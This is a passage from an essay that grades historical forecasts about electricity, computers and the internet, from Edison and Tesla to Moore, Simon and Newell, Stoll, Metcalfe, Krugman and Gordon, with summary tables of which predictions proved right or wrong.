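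His safety argument was partly sound. Overhead wires in New York were killing people, and alternating current at household frequencies is more dangerous than direct current at the same voltage. But he also wrote that alternating current passing through any living body meant "instantaneous death", and many people have survived such shocks. He told the public to be "absolutely assured" that burying the wires would not make them safe, because the insulation would decay and deaths would move to manholes and houses. Insulation did sometimes fail, but engineers improved it, and buried high-voltage cables became normal in cities.

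Westinghouse replied to Edison at once in the same magazine, and The New York Times' *Electric Lighting Can Be Made Safe* reviewed both articles that December. On 28 December 1889, Dredge wrote to warn Edison that *Engineering* was about to publish another reply, by Sebastian de Ferranti and Ince. Ferranti was then building a station at Deptford that would send alternating current to central London at 10,000 volts. His buried cables stayed in use for more than forty years.

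Edison's economic argument is harder to excuse than his fear of accidents. He dismissed saving copper as a mere question of investment, although using less copper had made his own lamps practical ten years earlier. He proposed instead to put a station at the centre of each small district, where he admitted land was expensive. He also had a financial interest in the outcome, though he pointed out that his company had bought the patents for an alternating-current system over his protest.

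Kelvin also misjudged alternating current. In 1893 he cabled the developers of Niagara Falls to urge them not to adopt it. They chose it, and their power reached Buffalo in 1896. Direct current remained in use in some places, and New York's last direct-current service ended in 2007. Some very long transmission lines now use direct current again, but almost all public supply is alternating.

### Factories

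Pearl Street opened in 1882, but electricity took decades to change how factories worked. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, examines this delay. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only about 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

The delay came partly from the way steam-powered factories were built. One engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power to each machine. The shafts turned whenever any machine was running, and the need to keep them short encouraged tall buildings crowded around the engine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but left the work organised as before.

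The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But a working steam-powered mill was often too valuable to scrap, so the new layout spread as firms built new plants, especially in growing industries. Cheaper power from central stations also helped.

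Productivity growth in American manufacturing then rose sharply in the 1920s. Comparing industries, David found that growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. That doesn't prove that motors caused half of it, since the industries that installed the most motors were probably changing in other ways too. The timing of the acceleration is more certain than its cause. Someone in 1900 would have been right to say that electricity had not yet transformed the factory but wrong to conclude that it never would.

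Enthusiasts also expected electricity to spread industry across the countryside. Henry Ford, who thought the era of the big city was over, opened about twenty small plants in Michigan villages, many of them powered by rivers. They employed a few thousand people at most, while his River Rouge works near Detroit employed about 100,000. Electric power, and even more so lorries and roads, helped factories leave crowded city centres for cheaper land, but most manufacturing did not move to villages.

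### Housework and cheap power

In 1912 Edison told *Good Housekeeping* that electricity would free the housewife from drudgery and make her more an engineer than a labourer. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan tested this kind of claim in *More Work for Mother* (1983) and found that new appliances made particular tasks lighter but did not give most housewives much more free time.

Laundry shows how this happened. Many American families had sent washing out or hired a laundress, and the electric washing machine brought the job back into the house. Women also washed clothes more often, because standards of cleanliness rose. Servants disappeared from middle-class homes, and other technologies had already taken over work that men and children used to do, such as chopping wood. Cowan also stressed the benefits, noting that a housewife in 1950 could maintain by herself a standard of comfort that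 would have required several workers a century earlier.

Time-use figures support her. Joann Vanek (1974) compared surveys and found that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. Women who had taken jobs did far less and aren't included in those averages. Valerie Ramey (2009) estimated that the average for all women of working age fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965. So the work became lighter, but the hours fell much less than the advertising suggested.

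Charles Steinmetz, General Electric's leading engineer, is credited with predicting around 1915 that electricity would become too cheap to be worth metering, decades before the better-known promise about nuclear power. The average price American homes paid fell from about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1930 to about 2 cents in 1970. But the average home's use rose from about 550 kilowatt-hours a year to about 7,000, so its annual bill rose from roughly $33 to $140, not adjusted for inflation. Metering was still worthwhile because cheap power led people to use much more of it.

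### Tesla's wireless power

Nikola Tesla, whose motors had helped make alternating current useful, wanted to transmit power without wires. In 1900, after experiments in Colorado, he wrote in the *Century Magazine* that he could send it through the earth to any distance with little loss. The banker J. P. Morgan gave him $150,000, and Tesla began building a tower at Wardenclyffe on Long Island. Morgan refused to pay for more, the tower never transmitted power to customers, and a salvage company demolished it in 1917.

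In 1908 Tesla also predicted a cheap instrument, no bigger than a watch, that would let its owner hear speech or music from anywhere. Pocket radios and mobile phones now do this. A radio can amplify a signal, so it works even if it picks up only a tiny fraction of the transmitted energy, but a power system has to deliver most of its energy to the customer. Tesla wrongly expected the earth to carry energy efficiently enough for power as well as radio.

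### Grades

Skeptics were right on one of seven claims and enthusiasts on five of 13, though the sample consists mostly of famous people and is too small to give a base rate. The enthusiasts did best at predicting whether people would eventually adopt electricity. Both of their claims about very low prices were wrong, and neither of their claims about its effects was fully right.

These are the skeptical claims.

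| Who | When | Claim | Kind | Stated confidence | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preece | 1879 | Nobody can usefully subdivide the light | Feasibility | "absolute ignis fatuus" (about 99%) | Pearl Street, 1882 | Wrong |
| Schwendler | By 1879 | Dividing the light will fail | Feasibility | "must" | Same | Wrong |
| Schwendler | By 1879 | Arc lamps are too noisy for homes | Uptake | "simply unbearable" | Arcs stayed in streets and large halls | Right |
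| *The Engineer* | 1880 | Edison has not succeeded | Feasibility | Scornful | He had shown a working lamp | Wrong |
| Edison | 1889 | Alternating current will not last | Uptake | "no element of permanency" | It became the standard | Wrong |
| Edison | 1889 | Buried high-voltage wires cannot be safe | Feasibility | "absolutely assured" | Cities adopted them | Wrong |
| Kelvin | 1893 | Alternating current is a mistake for Niagara | Uptake | Flat | It supplied Buffalo from 1896 | Wrong |

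These are the enthusiastic ones.

| Who | When | Claim | Kind | Stated confidence | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison | 1878 | His new process can run 10,000 lights from one machine | Feasibility | "I can" | Subdivision worked, but by another method | Partly right |
| Edison | 1878 | The public will see the light in a few weeks | Timing | Flat | About 15 months | Wrong |
| Edison | 1878 | 500 horsepower can light lower New York | Feasibility | "I can" | Far too little | Wrong |
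| Edison | 1878 | People will discard gas lighting | Uptake | Flat | They did, over decades | Right |
| Edison | 1878 | The same wires will supply power and heat | Uptake | Flat | Motors and electric stoves became common | Right |
| *New York Sun* | 1878 | Electric light will cost about a twentieth as much as gas | Uptake | "computed" | About the same price at first | Wrong |
| Higgs | 1879 | Electric light will ultimately be in general use | Uptake | "beyond doubt" | It is | Right |
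| Thomson (Kelvin) | 1879 | Copper can carry Niagara's power hundreds of miles | Feasibility | Flat | Lines of about 240 miles by 1913 | Right |
| Tesla | 1900 | Power can travel any distance without wires | Feasibility | Flat | No such system exists | Wrong |
| Tesla | 1908 | A watch-sized receiver will pick up distant speech and music | Feasibility | Flat | Pocket radios and mobile phones | Right |
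| Edison | 1912 | Electricity will end household drudgery | Effect | Flat | Lighter work, but long hours persisted | Partly right |
| Steinmetz | About 1915 | Power will be too cheap to meter | Uptake | Flat, as credited | Homes still have meters | Wrong |
| Ford | 1920s | Industry will leave cities for small rural plants | Effect | Flat | Factories left city centres, but few went to villages | Partly right |

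## Computers

Early estimates of how many computers a country would need, like Steinmetz's forecast about electricity, did not account for how much more of something people use once it becomes cheap.

### How many computers a country needs

Nobody has found a source for Thomas Watson's supposed remark about five computers, but there is better evidence that the British mathematician Douglas Hartree said something like it. The LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* quotes him as saying in 1950 that Cambridge, Manchester and the National Physical Laboratory each had a computer, that there ought to be one in Scotland, "but that's about all". The personal website Aldermary reprints a visitor's recollection that Hartree thought three machines could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. Both estimates were far too low, as Britain had hundreds of computers by the early 1960s.

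Hartree said in 1946 that computers might well influence civilisation as much as nuclear power. That year he also supported Manchester's request for money to build a computer. Sir Charles Darwin opposed the request because he thought one machine was enough. According to a profile in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2009), Hartree was the first person from outside the United States to program ENIAC, the American electronic calculator.

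His estimate was reasonable if computers were only for scientific calculation. He had told a newspaper that the new machines made one field of human activity 1,000 times faster. At that rate, four machines could do the work of 4,000 people with desk calculators, or 12,000 if the machines ran day and night. Britain probably employed fewer people than that on scientific calculation.

Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I calculator, is also famous for a low estimate of how many computers the country would need. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documentary evidence that Aiken once said one or two would suffice, but he was referring to a special kind of use, not to everything the United States might want to compute. A remark he made in 1956 is easier to grade. He said that if a machine for solving differential equations had the same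 basic logic as one for making out a department store's bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence" he had ever encountered.

By 1951 the catering firm J. Lyons was already calculating the cost of its bakery products on LEO, an office computer it had adapted from Cambridge's scientific computer, EDSAC. Hartree had helped by inviting the Lyons team to Cambridge. LEO later ran the firm's payroll. A computer that keeps its program in memory can switch from solving equations to calculating wages when someone loads a different program, so every large office was a potential customer. Computers then became cheap enough for uses that nobody would have paid for in 1950, such as writing letters and playing games.

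### Moore's extrapolation

The cost of computing fell because manufacturers learned to put more components on each integrated circuit, a single chip that holds many transistors. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast the number of components per chip at which each component would cost least to make. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

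There is a cheapest number because two effects pull in opposite directions. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip over more of them, but it also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. If a chip costs C to process and has n components, and a share Y of such chips work, each working component costs

C / (nY)

In a simple model, each component has a small chance d of a fatal defect, so the fraction Y of n-component chips that work is about e^(−dn). The cost per component is then lowest at n = 1/d. If that minimum is at 50 components, there is an average of one fatal defect per 50 components. If engineers halve the defect rate, the number of components that minimizes the cost per component doubles.

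Moore had few data points. The Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five, from 1959 to 1964. But he also checked whether anything would stop the trend. Existing methods could place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental obstacle to higher yields, and he argued that a flat chip could shed its heat. His forecast needed only improvements to methods that already worked, with no equivalent of Newcomb's new metal or force.

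Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that potential customers had doubted that integrated circuits could be made reliably. Only 10–20% of transistors came out working, so critics argued that a circuit of eight would work with probability 0.2⁸, or about one time in 390,000. Like William Preece's case against subdividing electric light, this argument used correct arithmetic but a bad assumption, in this case that the transistors would fail independently. Transistors side by side on a chip go through the same processing and tend to work or fail together. By 1965 ordinary integrated circuits had yields comparable to those of single transistors.

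In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore reported that the complexity of integrated circuits had roughly doubled every year, as he had forecast. It had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to designs that wasted less space.

Moore's 1965 forecast was for the chips with the lowest cost per component, but the 1975 figures were for the most complex chips available. Most memory chips sold in 1975 stored 4,096 bits or fewer, which suggests about 10,000 components per chip. By that stricter measure, his forecast was several times too high, but it was right by the measure he used in 1975. Few other ten-year forecasts of a thousandfold change have come so close.

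In 1975 Moore also predicted that growth in chip complexity would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980, since designers had almost no wasted space left to remove. The slowdown came at once, because the type of memory chip he had been counting on lost data when stray radiation hit it. He was right about the new rate but expected it to begin about five years later than it did.

Moore's law later became a target for chipmakers. According to Moore, they noticed that a new generation of chips arrived every three years and moved to two-year cycles to get ahead of competitors. The prediction's accuracy after that is weaker evidence of foresight than its accuracy in the first decade, when the industry was not yet consciously following it.

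Other trends in the chip industry did not continue. Moore noted in 1975 that the silicon wafers from which chips are cut had been growing about as fast as the chips. Had that trend continued, wafers would have been 57 inches wide in 2000, but those in use when he looked back in 2006 were about 12 inches wide.

Demand was again harder to foresee than the technology. At a 1964 panel, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse said a single wafer would hold 250,000 logic gates, the small circuits from which computers are built. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments said the whole industry would be making 750 million gates a year in about ten years. Together these forecasts implied a world market of 3,000 wafers a year. Moore thought at the time that Knowles's figure was ridiculous and Haggerty's was perceptive, but Knowles turned out to be right and Haggerty's figure was far too low.

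### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in elementary logic. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a speech that Simon had given in November 1957. It contained four predictions for the next ten years, which a 1997 mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, quotes:

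- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

None of Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions had come true by the end of 1967. The best chess programs were still well below master level in 1968, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions. That year the Scottish chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, nearly 30 years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

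Computing speed accounts for much of the delay. A chess program written in 1957 for the IBM 704 examined about 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or about six a second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second. Speed therefore doubled 25 times in 40 years, or once every 19 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. Better search methods and specially designed chips also helped Deep Blue. Simon and Newell could not have made this calculation, because nobody in 1957 knew how much speed a champion would need. They had no measured trend like Moore's and based their ten-year forecast on an impression of rapid progress on small problems.

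When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they devised the strategy themselves. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. That would make the prediction 29 years late. If the Robbins conjecture is considered too minor, two proofs from 2026 are candidates. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. In November Andreas Maier described an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI that month, that establishes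 exactly how the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. By this stricter standard, the prediction came true almost 59 years late.

It is harder to say when the music prediction came true. A computer at the University of Illinois had already composed a string quartet by 1957, but the piece was a curiosity. In 1997 an audience mistook a piece by David Cope's program for Bach, so a fair estimate is that the prediction came true thirty years late. Psychologists adopted ideas such as storage and retrieval from computing, but most of their theories have never taken the form of programs.

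In 1965 Simon went further, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This had not happened by 1985. By the end of 2026, AI could do a large share of skilled office work, but machines still could not do much ordinary physical work, such as nursing or house repairs.

Simon and Newell correctly predicted that a computer would beat the chess champion, prove an important theorem and write admired music, but each happened about three decades or more later than they predicted. After hearing the speech, expecting all three within a working lifetime would have been much more accurate than planning for 1967.

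### Dreyfus's criticism

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that early programs succeeded because their problems were small and had exact rules. A person reading a sentence or looking at a room picks out what matters without working through a list, and Dreyfus did not believe programmers could write rules for this. He compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon.

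Dreyfus's criticism was right about the methods of the 1960s. In 1966 an American government committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Over the next two decades, programs built from hand-written rules did useful work in narrow fields but remained brittle outside those fields. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh also credited Dreyfus with foresight on this point.

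Dreyfus also made a much stronger claim. He sorted intelligent activities into four classes and listed no possible kind of program for the fourth, which included translating ordinary language in context, solving riddles and recognising distorted patterns. Computers now do all three. His defenders can reply that today's systems learn from enormous numbers of examples rather than follow the kind of hand-written rules he criticised. That defends his criticism of such rules but not his stronger claim, because the systems still run on digital computers and lack the body he thought human-like intelligence required. Like Newcomb on flight, he wrongly concluded from the failure of known methods that no method could work.

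### The automation alarm

In the mid-1960s many Americans feared that computers would soon put millions of people out of work. The historian McGee calls this an "automation panic" in *Confronting Automation*. People who raised the alarm count here as enthusiasts because they expected computers to change a great deal.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson the best-known warning about computers and jobs in 1964. The committee argued that computers combined with automatic machines could produce almost unlimited output with less and less labour. Productivity was growing by more than 3.5% a year, and unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% so far that decade. The committee attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's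 own efforts. It warned that private firms might create no significant number of jobs in the coming years, and that Black unemployment could not be expected to drop substantially.

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress had set up, rejected the idea that a "glut of productivity" was about to make jobs obsolete. It also rejected complacency, because automation was displacing particular workers in particular places.

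The commission agreed that productivity was rising quickly, but blamed unemployment on weak demand. If output per hour rises 3% a year, the labour force grows 1.5%, and average working hours fall 0.5%, output has to grow by 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4% a year to keep unemployment steady. American output had grown only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960. Since 1960 it had grown more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment had fallen. The two groups disagreed mainly over whether demand could keep growing fast enough, which the committee doubted.

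Events over the next few years supported the commission's view. The Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, puts unemployment at 5.0% in August 1964 and 3.8% when the report came out in February 1966. Vietnam War spending contributed to the later part of that decline, but unemployment had begun falling before the war expanded. Among Black and other non-white workers, it dropped from nearly 10% in 1964 to a little over 6% in 1969. Private employers added about 15 million jobs between 1964 and 1974.

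The commission also published the Labor Department's projection of 75.9 million non-farm payroll jobs in 1975. The actual number was about 77 million. The projection assumed 3% unemployment, and a recession had pushed the rate to 8.5%, but the job total was still close because far more people wanted work than the forecasters expected. Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, found that the department's projections from 1965 onward were all too low for 1980, mostly because they underestimated how many women would take jobs. Forecasters also overestimated how much automation would reduce jobs in some occupations. Carey and Kasunic (1982) reported many more jobs for cashiers and bank tellers in 1980 than the department had projected, despite talk of a cashless society.

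The commission's forecast of the pace of technology was also good. One of its studies followed 20 major innovations and found that the time from discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. It concluded that most discoveries likely to affect the economy within ten years were already in commercial development, and that a sharp break in technical progress was unlikely. The microprocessor arrived in 1971 and was based on integrated circuits, which companies were already selling in 1966.

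### Solow and the missing productivity

Robert Solow, one of the commission's two economists, later made the best-known skeptical remark about computers and growth: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." It appeared in the *New York Times Book Review* on 12 July 1987, according to Reed College's *Case of the Day*.

He was right about the statistics. Output per hour in American business grew about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but only about 1.5% a year from then until 1995. Meanwhile, computers rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27% of real equipment investment by 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

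*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed explanations for why computers had not shown up in productivity statistics. One was that computers were still a small share of business capital, most of which was buildings and other machinery. Computers' direct contribution to growth is roughly their share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of the computer stock. If they earn 1% of income and the stock grows 25% a year, they add only 0.25 percentage points to annual growth. Another explanation was that the gains were delayed, as Paul David found with electric motors in factories.

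Productivity growth then doubled to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2005. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to making and using information technology, and Solow agreed in 2000 that computers were now visible in the statistics. But growth fell back to about 1.5% a year after 2005, and Starr wrote in a review of the optimistic book *The Second Machine Age* that recent technology had not brought sustained gains. Solow's remark was wrong if read as a forecast that computers would never raise productivity, and people who expected the faster growth of the late 1990s to be permanent were wrong too.

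### Grades

Skeptics were right on five of ten gradable claims, and enthusiasts on three of twelve. Skeptics did best on computers' effects, with all three claims right, and worst on how many computers people would want. Four of the enthusiasts' nine misses come from a single speech by Simon and Newell, so they are not independent.

| Side | Who | When | Claim | Kind | Stated confidence | Outcome | Grade |
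|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Darwin | 1946 | One machine could handle all Britain's problems | Uptake | "very possible" | Hundreds by the early 1960s | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Aiken | Late 1940s | One or two computers will suffice | Uptake | Flat, about a special use | Too little context | Ungradable |
| Skeptic | Hartree | 1950 | Britain needs about four computers | Uptake | "that's about all" | Hundreds by the early 1960s | Wrong |
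| Skeptic | Aiken | 1956 | Scientific and billing machines will not share a basic logic | Feasibility | "most amazing coincidence" otherwise | LEO already did both kinds of work | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Critics of integrated circuits | Early 1960s | Yields will be hopelessly low | Feasibility | Flat, as Moore recalled | Yields matched single transistors by 1965 | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Dreyfus | 1965 | The methods of the 1960s will stall outside narrow problems | Feasibility | Flat | They did | Right |
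| Skeptic | Dreyfus | 1972 | No program can translate language in context or solve riddles | Feasibility | Flat | Computers do both | Wrong |
| Skeptic | Levy | 1968 | No computer will beat him at chess within ten years | Timing | A bet | He won in 1978 | Right |
| Skeptic | National Commission | 1966 | No sharp break in technical progress within ten years | Effect | "nor is it likely" | None occurred | Right |
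| Skeptic | National Commission | 1966 | 75.9 million non-farm payroll jobs in 1975 | Effect | A projection | About 77 million | Right |
| Skeptic | Solow | 1987 | Computers do not show in productivity statistics | Effect | Flat | True until about 1995 | Right |
| Enthusiast | Hartree | 1946 | Computers may influence civilisation as much as nuclear power | Effect | "may well be" | "May" fits any outcome | Ungradable |
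| Enthusiast | Knowles | 1964 | 250,000 logic gates on one wafer | Feasibility | Flat | Achieved | Right |
| Enthusiast | Haggerty | 1964 | 750 million gates a year in about ten years | Uptake | Flat | Far too low | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Moore | 1965 | 65,000 components per chip by 1975 | Timing | "no reason to believe" otherwise | Reached by the most complex chips | Right |
| Enthusiast | Moore | 1965 | Home computers, electronic car controls and portable communications | Uptake | "will lead to" | All became common | Right |
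| Enthusiast | Moore | 1975 | Doubling will slow to every two years by about 1980 | Timing | "might" | It slowed at once | Partly right |
| Enthusiast | Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer chess champion in ten years | Timing | "willing to make" the prediction | 1997 | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Simon and Newell | 1957 | Important new theorem in ten years | Timing | Same | 1996 or 2026 | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Simon and Newell | 1957 | Critically accepted music in ten years | Timing | Same | About the 1990s | Wrong |
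| Enthusiast | Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most psychological theories will be programs in ten years | Uptake | Same | Never happened | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work within twenty years | Timing | Flat | Not by 1985, nor by 2026 | Wrong |
| Enthusiast | Ad Hoc Committee | 1964 | No significant private job creation in coming years | Effect | Conditional on automation of services | About 15 million jobs in ten years | Wrong |
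| Enthusiast | Ad Hoc Committee | 1964 | Black unemployment will not drop substantially | Effect | "cannot be expected to" | Down by about a third by 1969 | Wrong |

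## The internet

Many predictions about the internet appeared in magazines as the public was first going online, so their dates and wording are easy to check. The networks that became the internet had linked universities and government laboratories since 1969. The World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that runs on the internet, became popular only in the mid-1990s, when graphical browsers made it easy to use.

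### Stoll's essay

The astronomer Clifford Stoll had been online for two decades when *Newsweek* published his essay "The Internet? Bah!" on 27 February 1995. Poynter (2015) calls it "breathtakingly off target". *In 1995, this astronomer predicted the Internet's greatest failure* (Howard, 2017) credits Stoll with foreseeing what would go wrong. Both judgments are defensible because the essay makes several separate claims.

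Stoll was mostly wrong about what people would do online. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, but the weekday circulation of American papers fell from about 58 million in 1995 to about 21 million in 2022 as readers moved to the web. He scoffed at Nicholas Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and Amazon began selling books in July 1995. He also ridiculed online airline tickets, restaurant reservations and shopping, all of which became ordinary. He was right that shops would not become obsolete, since online sales were only about a sixth of American retail sales in 2025. The 1995 Blog (2015) quotes another prediction he made in 1995, in his book *Silicon Snake Oil*, that video on demand would "remain a dream".

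Stoll also denied that any computer network would change the way government works. He cited a candidate in Westchester County, New York, who put every press release and position paper on an electronic bulletin board that attracted fewer than 30 voters. This was a poor test because few households had a modem then. Most American taxpayers now file their returns electronically.

He was right that no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher. Schools still depend on teachers, and pupils on average learned less when the pandemic moved classes online. His complaint about unreliable information was partly right. He had spent 15 minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar among hundreds of files, one of them a biography by an eighth-grader. Search engines made such facts easy to find within a few years, but they didn't provide the editing he found lacking. The harassment and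 anonymous threats he described on Usenet, an early discussion network, also persisted.

The technical faults Stoll's essay described, such as poor screens, heavy laptops and the lack of a safe way to pay, largely disappeared because companies could make money by fixing them, but the faults in how people behaved mostly remained. Stoll's long experience may even have misled him. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018) notes that *Silicon Snake Oil* contains little about the web, which was then changing who used the internet and how.

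Stoll later called the essay a "howler" and said he had been arguing against claims that the internet would solve everyone's problems. People still misquote him. For example, The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints the whole essay but introduces it with a quotation about hardware and software peaking in the mid-1990s that isn't in the essay.

### Metcalfe's collapse

Bob Metcalfe was an unlikely skeptic. He had invented Ethernet, the standard way of linking computers within a building, and founded the networking company 3Com. In his *InfoWorld* column of 4 December 1995, he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". The archive at Elon University preserves several of the 11 reasons he gave:

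- The network dealt badly with overloads, and customers who paid a flat rate would never finance the capacity it needed.
- Video would either fail to work on people's computers or overwhelm the network, and without video the internet would lose the energy to keep expanding.
- Investors would see the financial results in January and refuse to fund further losses.
- Large companies would fill their web pages with product literature and get no visitors.

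The worry about overload had a precedent in 1986, when congestion slowed one connection in Berkeley, California, about a thousandfold. But engineers then changed the software so that computers send data more slowly when some of it goes missing. Metcalfe was also wrong about video, because internet traffic grew roughly tenfold in 1996 with very little video. Investors did lose patience, but not until 2000, and by then they had paid for far too much capacity.

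Metcalfe promised to eat his column predicting the internet's collapse if he was wrong, and in April 1997 he ate it in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference. Metcalfe (1997) explained in *Eating My Collapse Column* that there had been no "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lose a billion hours of access in total. In the worst outage of 1996, at the online service AOL, users lost 118 million hours, about 12% of that. If 50 million people were using the internet, a gigalapse would have meant all of them losing access for 20 hours.

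Metcalfe apologised, but added that he stood by his story because the internet had slowed down and suffered large outages. By the following year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse*, he was saying that he had predicted the internet would "slow down and break down occasionally", and that he had been almost right. That forecast would have been correct, but it was milder than the one he had published.

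### Krugman and the fax machine

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, Krugman (1998) counted about a third of the 100 innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list as having happened, fewer than the 45% that Albright's panel later accepted. He concluded that technology had progressed less than people expected, then made six forecasts of his own. The best known is that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" and that by 2005 its effect on the economy would clearly be no greater than the fax machine's.

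Krugman based this prediction on a flaw in Metcalfe's law, which concerns the number of possible connections in a network. A network of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so growing from one million members to 100 million multiplies the pairs by about 10,000. Krugman objected that most people have nothing to say to each other. He was right that most of those pairs are worthless, but this is no reason for growth to stop. If each member cares about only 100 others, the same growth multiplies the useful connections by 100, and each newcomer still joins to reach the 100 people they care about.

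Most of his other forecasts also did badly, as Econlib (2010) points out. He expected productivity growth to fall sharply in 1998, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 3.1%, up from 1.9% the year before. He expected inflation of more than 3% in 1999, but it was a little over 2%. He predicted that jobs for computer specialists would decline, and they did after 2000, but they recovered within the decade. He also predicted that the phrase "information economy" would come to sound silly, which never happened. But his forecast of a raw-materials crunch within 20 years came true in 2008, when oil and food prices soared.

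In May 2000 the philosopher Nick Bostrom criticised Krugman's comparison of the internet to the fax machine, remarking that Cisco, which made network equipment, was surely worth more than the world's entire fax industry. Hanson (2000), in *Krugman critiques Dow 36K*, replied that Krugman was allowing himself some hyperbole. Bostrom's argument was weaker than it looked, because a company's market value reflects forecasts of its profits. Cisco's shares had lost more than four-fifths of their value by late 2002.

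Twenty-five years after the column, Krugman conceded that he had been wrong to predict the internet would peter out, but argued that productivity figures proved technology skeptics right "hands down". He compared growth over successive 25-year periods and found no great boom after the internet arrived. He also asked whether broadband had made more difference than the washing machine, though Cowan's history of housework suggests that washing machines saved less time than one might think.

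The date in Krugman's forecast, 2005, weakens his defence. The San Francisco Fed's *Labor Productivity in a Pandemic* puts productivity growth at about 3.25% a year from 1996 to 2004 and credits information technology, including the internet. After nine years at that rate, output per hour was about 17% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate of 1.5%. Nobody knows how much of this gain came from the internet alone, but even a tenth of it would surely exceed the fax machine's effect. Productivity growth slowed after 2005, but this did not reverse the earlier gain.

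### Gordon's comparison with electricity

The economist Robert Gordon made a more careful case. Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, compared computers and the internet with the inventions of 1860–1900, among them electric light and motors, the car, the telephone and indoor plumbing. He accepted that productivity had surged since 1995 and asked where the growth was coming from. He started with the equation

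growth in output per hour = m + (1 − b)(k − h)

Here k − h is the growth of capital per hour worked, and 1 − b, typically about a third, is how strongly output responds to capital. If capital per hour grows 3% a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth. The remainder, m, is multi-factor productivity, which rises when people get more output from the same labour and capital. If the internet was transforming business, m should have been rising across the economy.

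Output per hour grew 2.82% a year from late 1995 to late 1999. Gordon attributed 0.54 points of that to the business cycle, because when demand rises, firms get more from existing staff before they hire. The remaining 2.28% was 0.81 points faster than the earlier trend. Making computers more efficiently and giving workers more of them accounted for 0.62 points of the increase. Changes in price measurement and a more skilled workforce explained the rest. In the 88% of the economy outside durable manufacturing, growth in multifactor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) had slowed.

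Gordon gave several reasons why so much investment had produced so little. People have a fixed amount of time, so an hour online replaces an hour of television or reading. Booksellers built websites to defend their sales against Amazon, but this moved business between firms without creating much of it. Mail-order companies paid for websites and kept printing catalogues. Office workers used fast connections to shop and trade shares. Gordon's own computer was 60 times as fast as his 1983 machine, but he could not type or think any faster.

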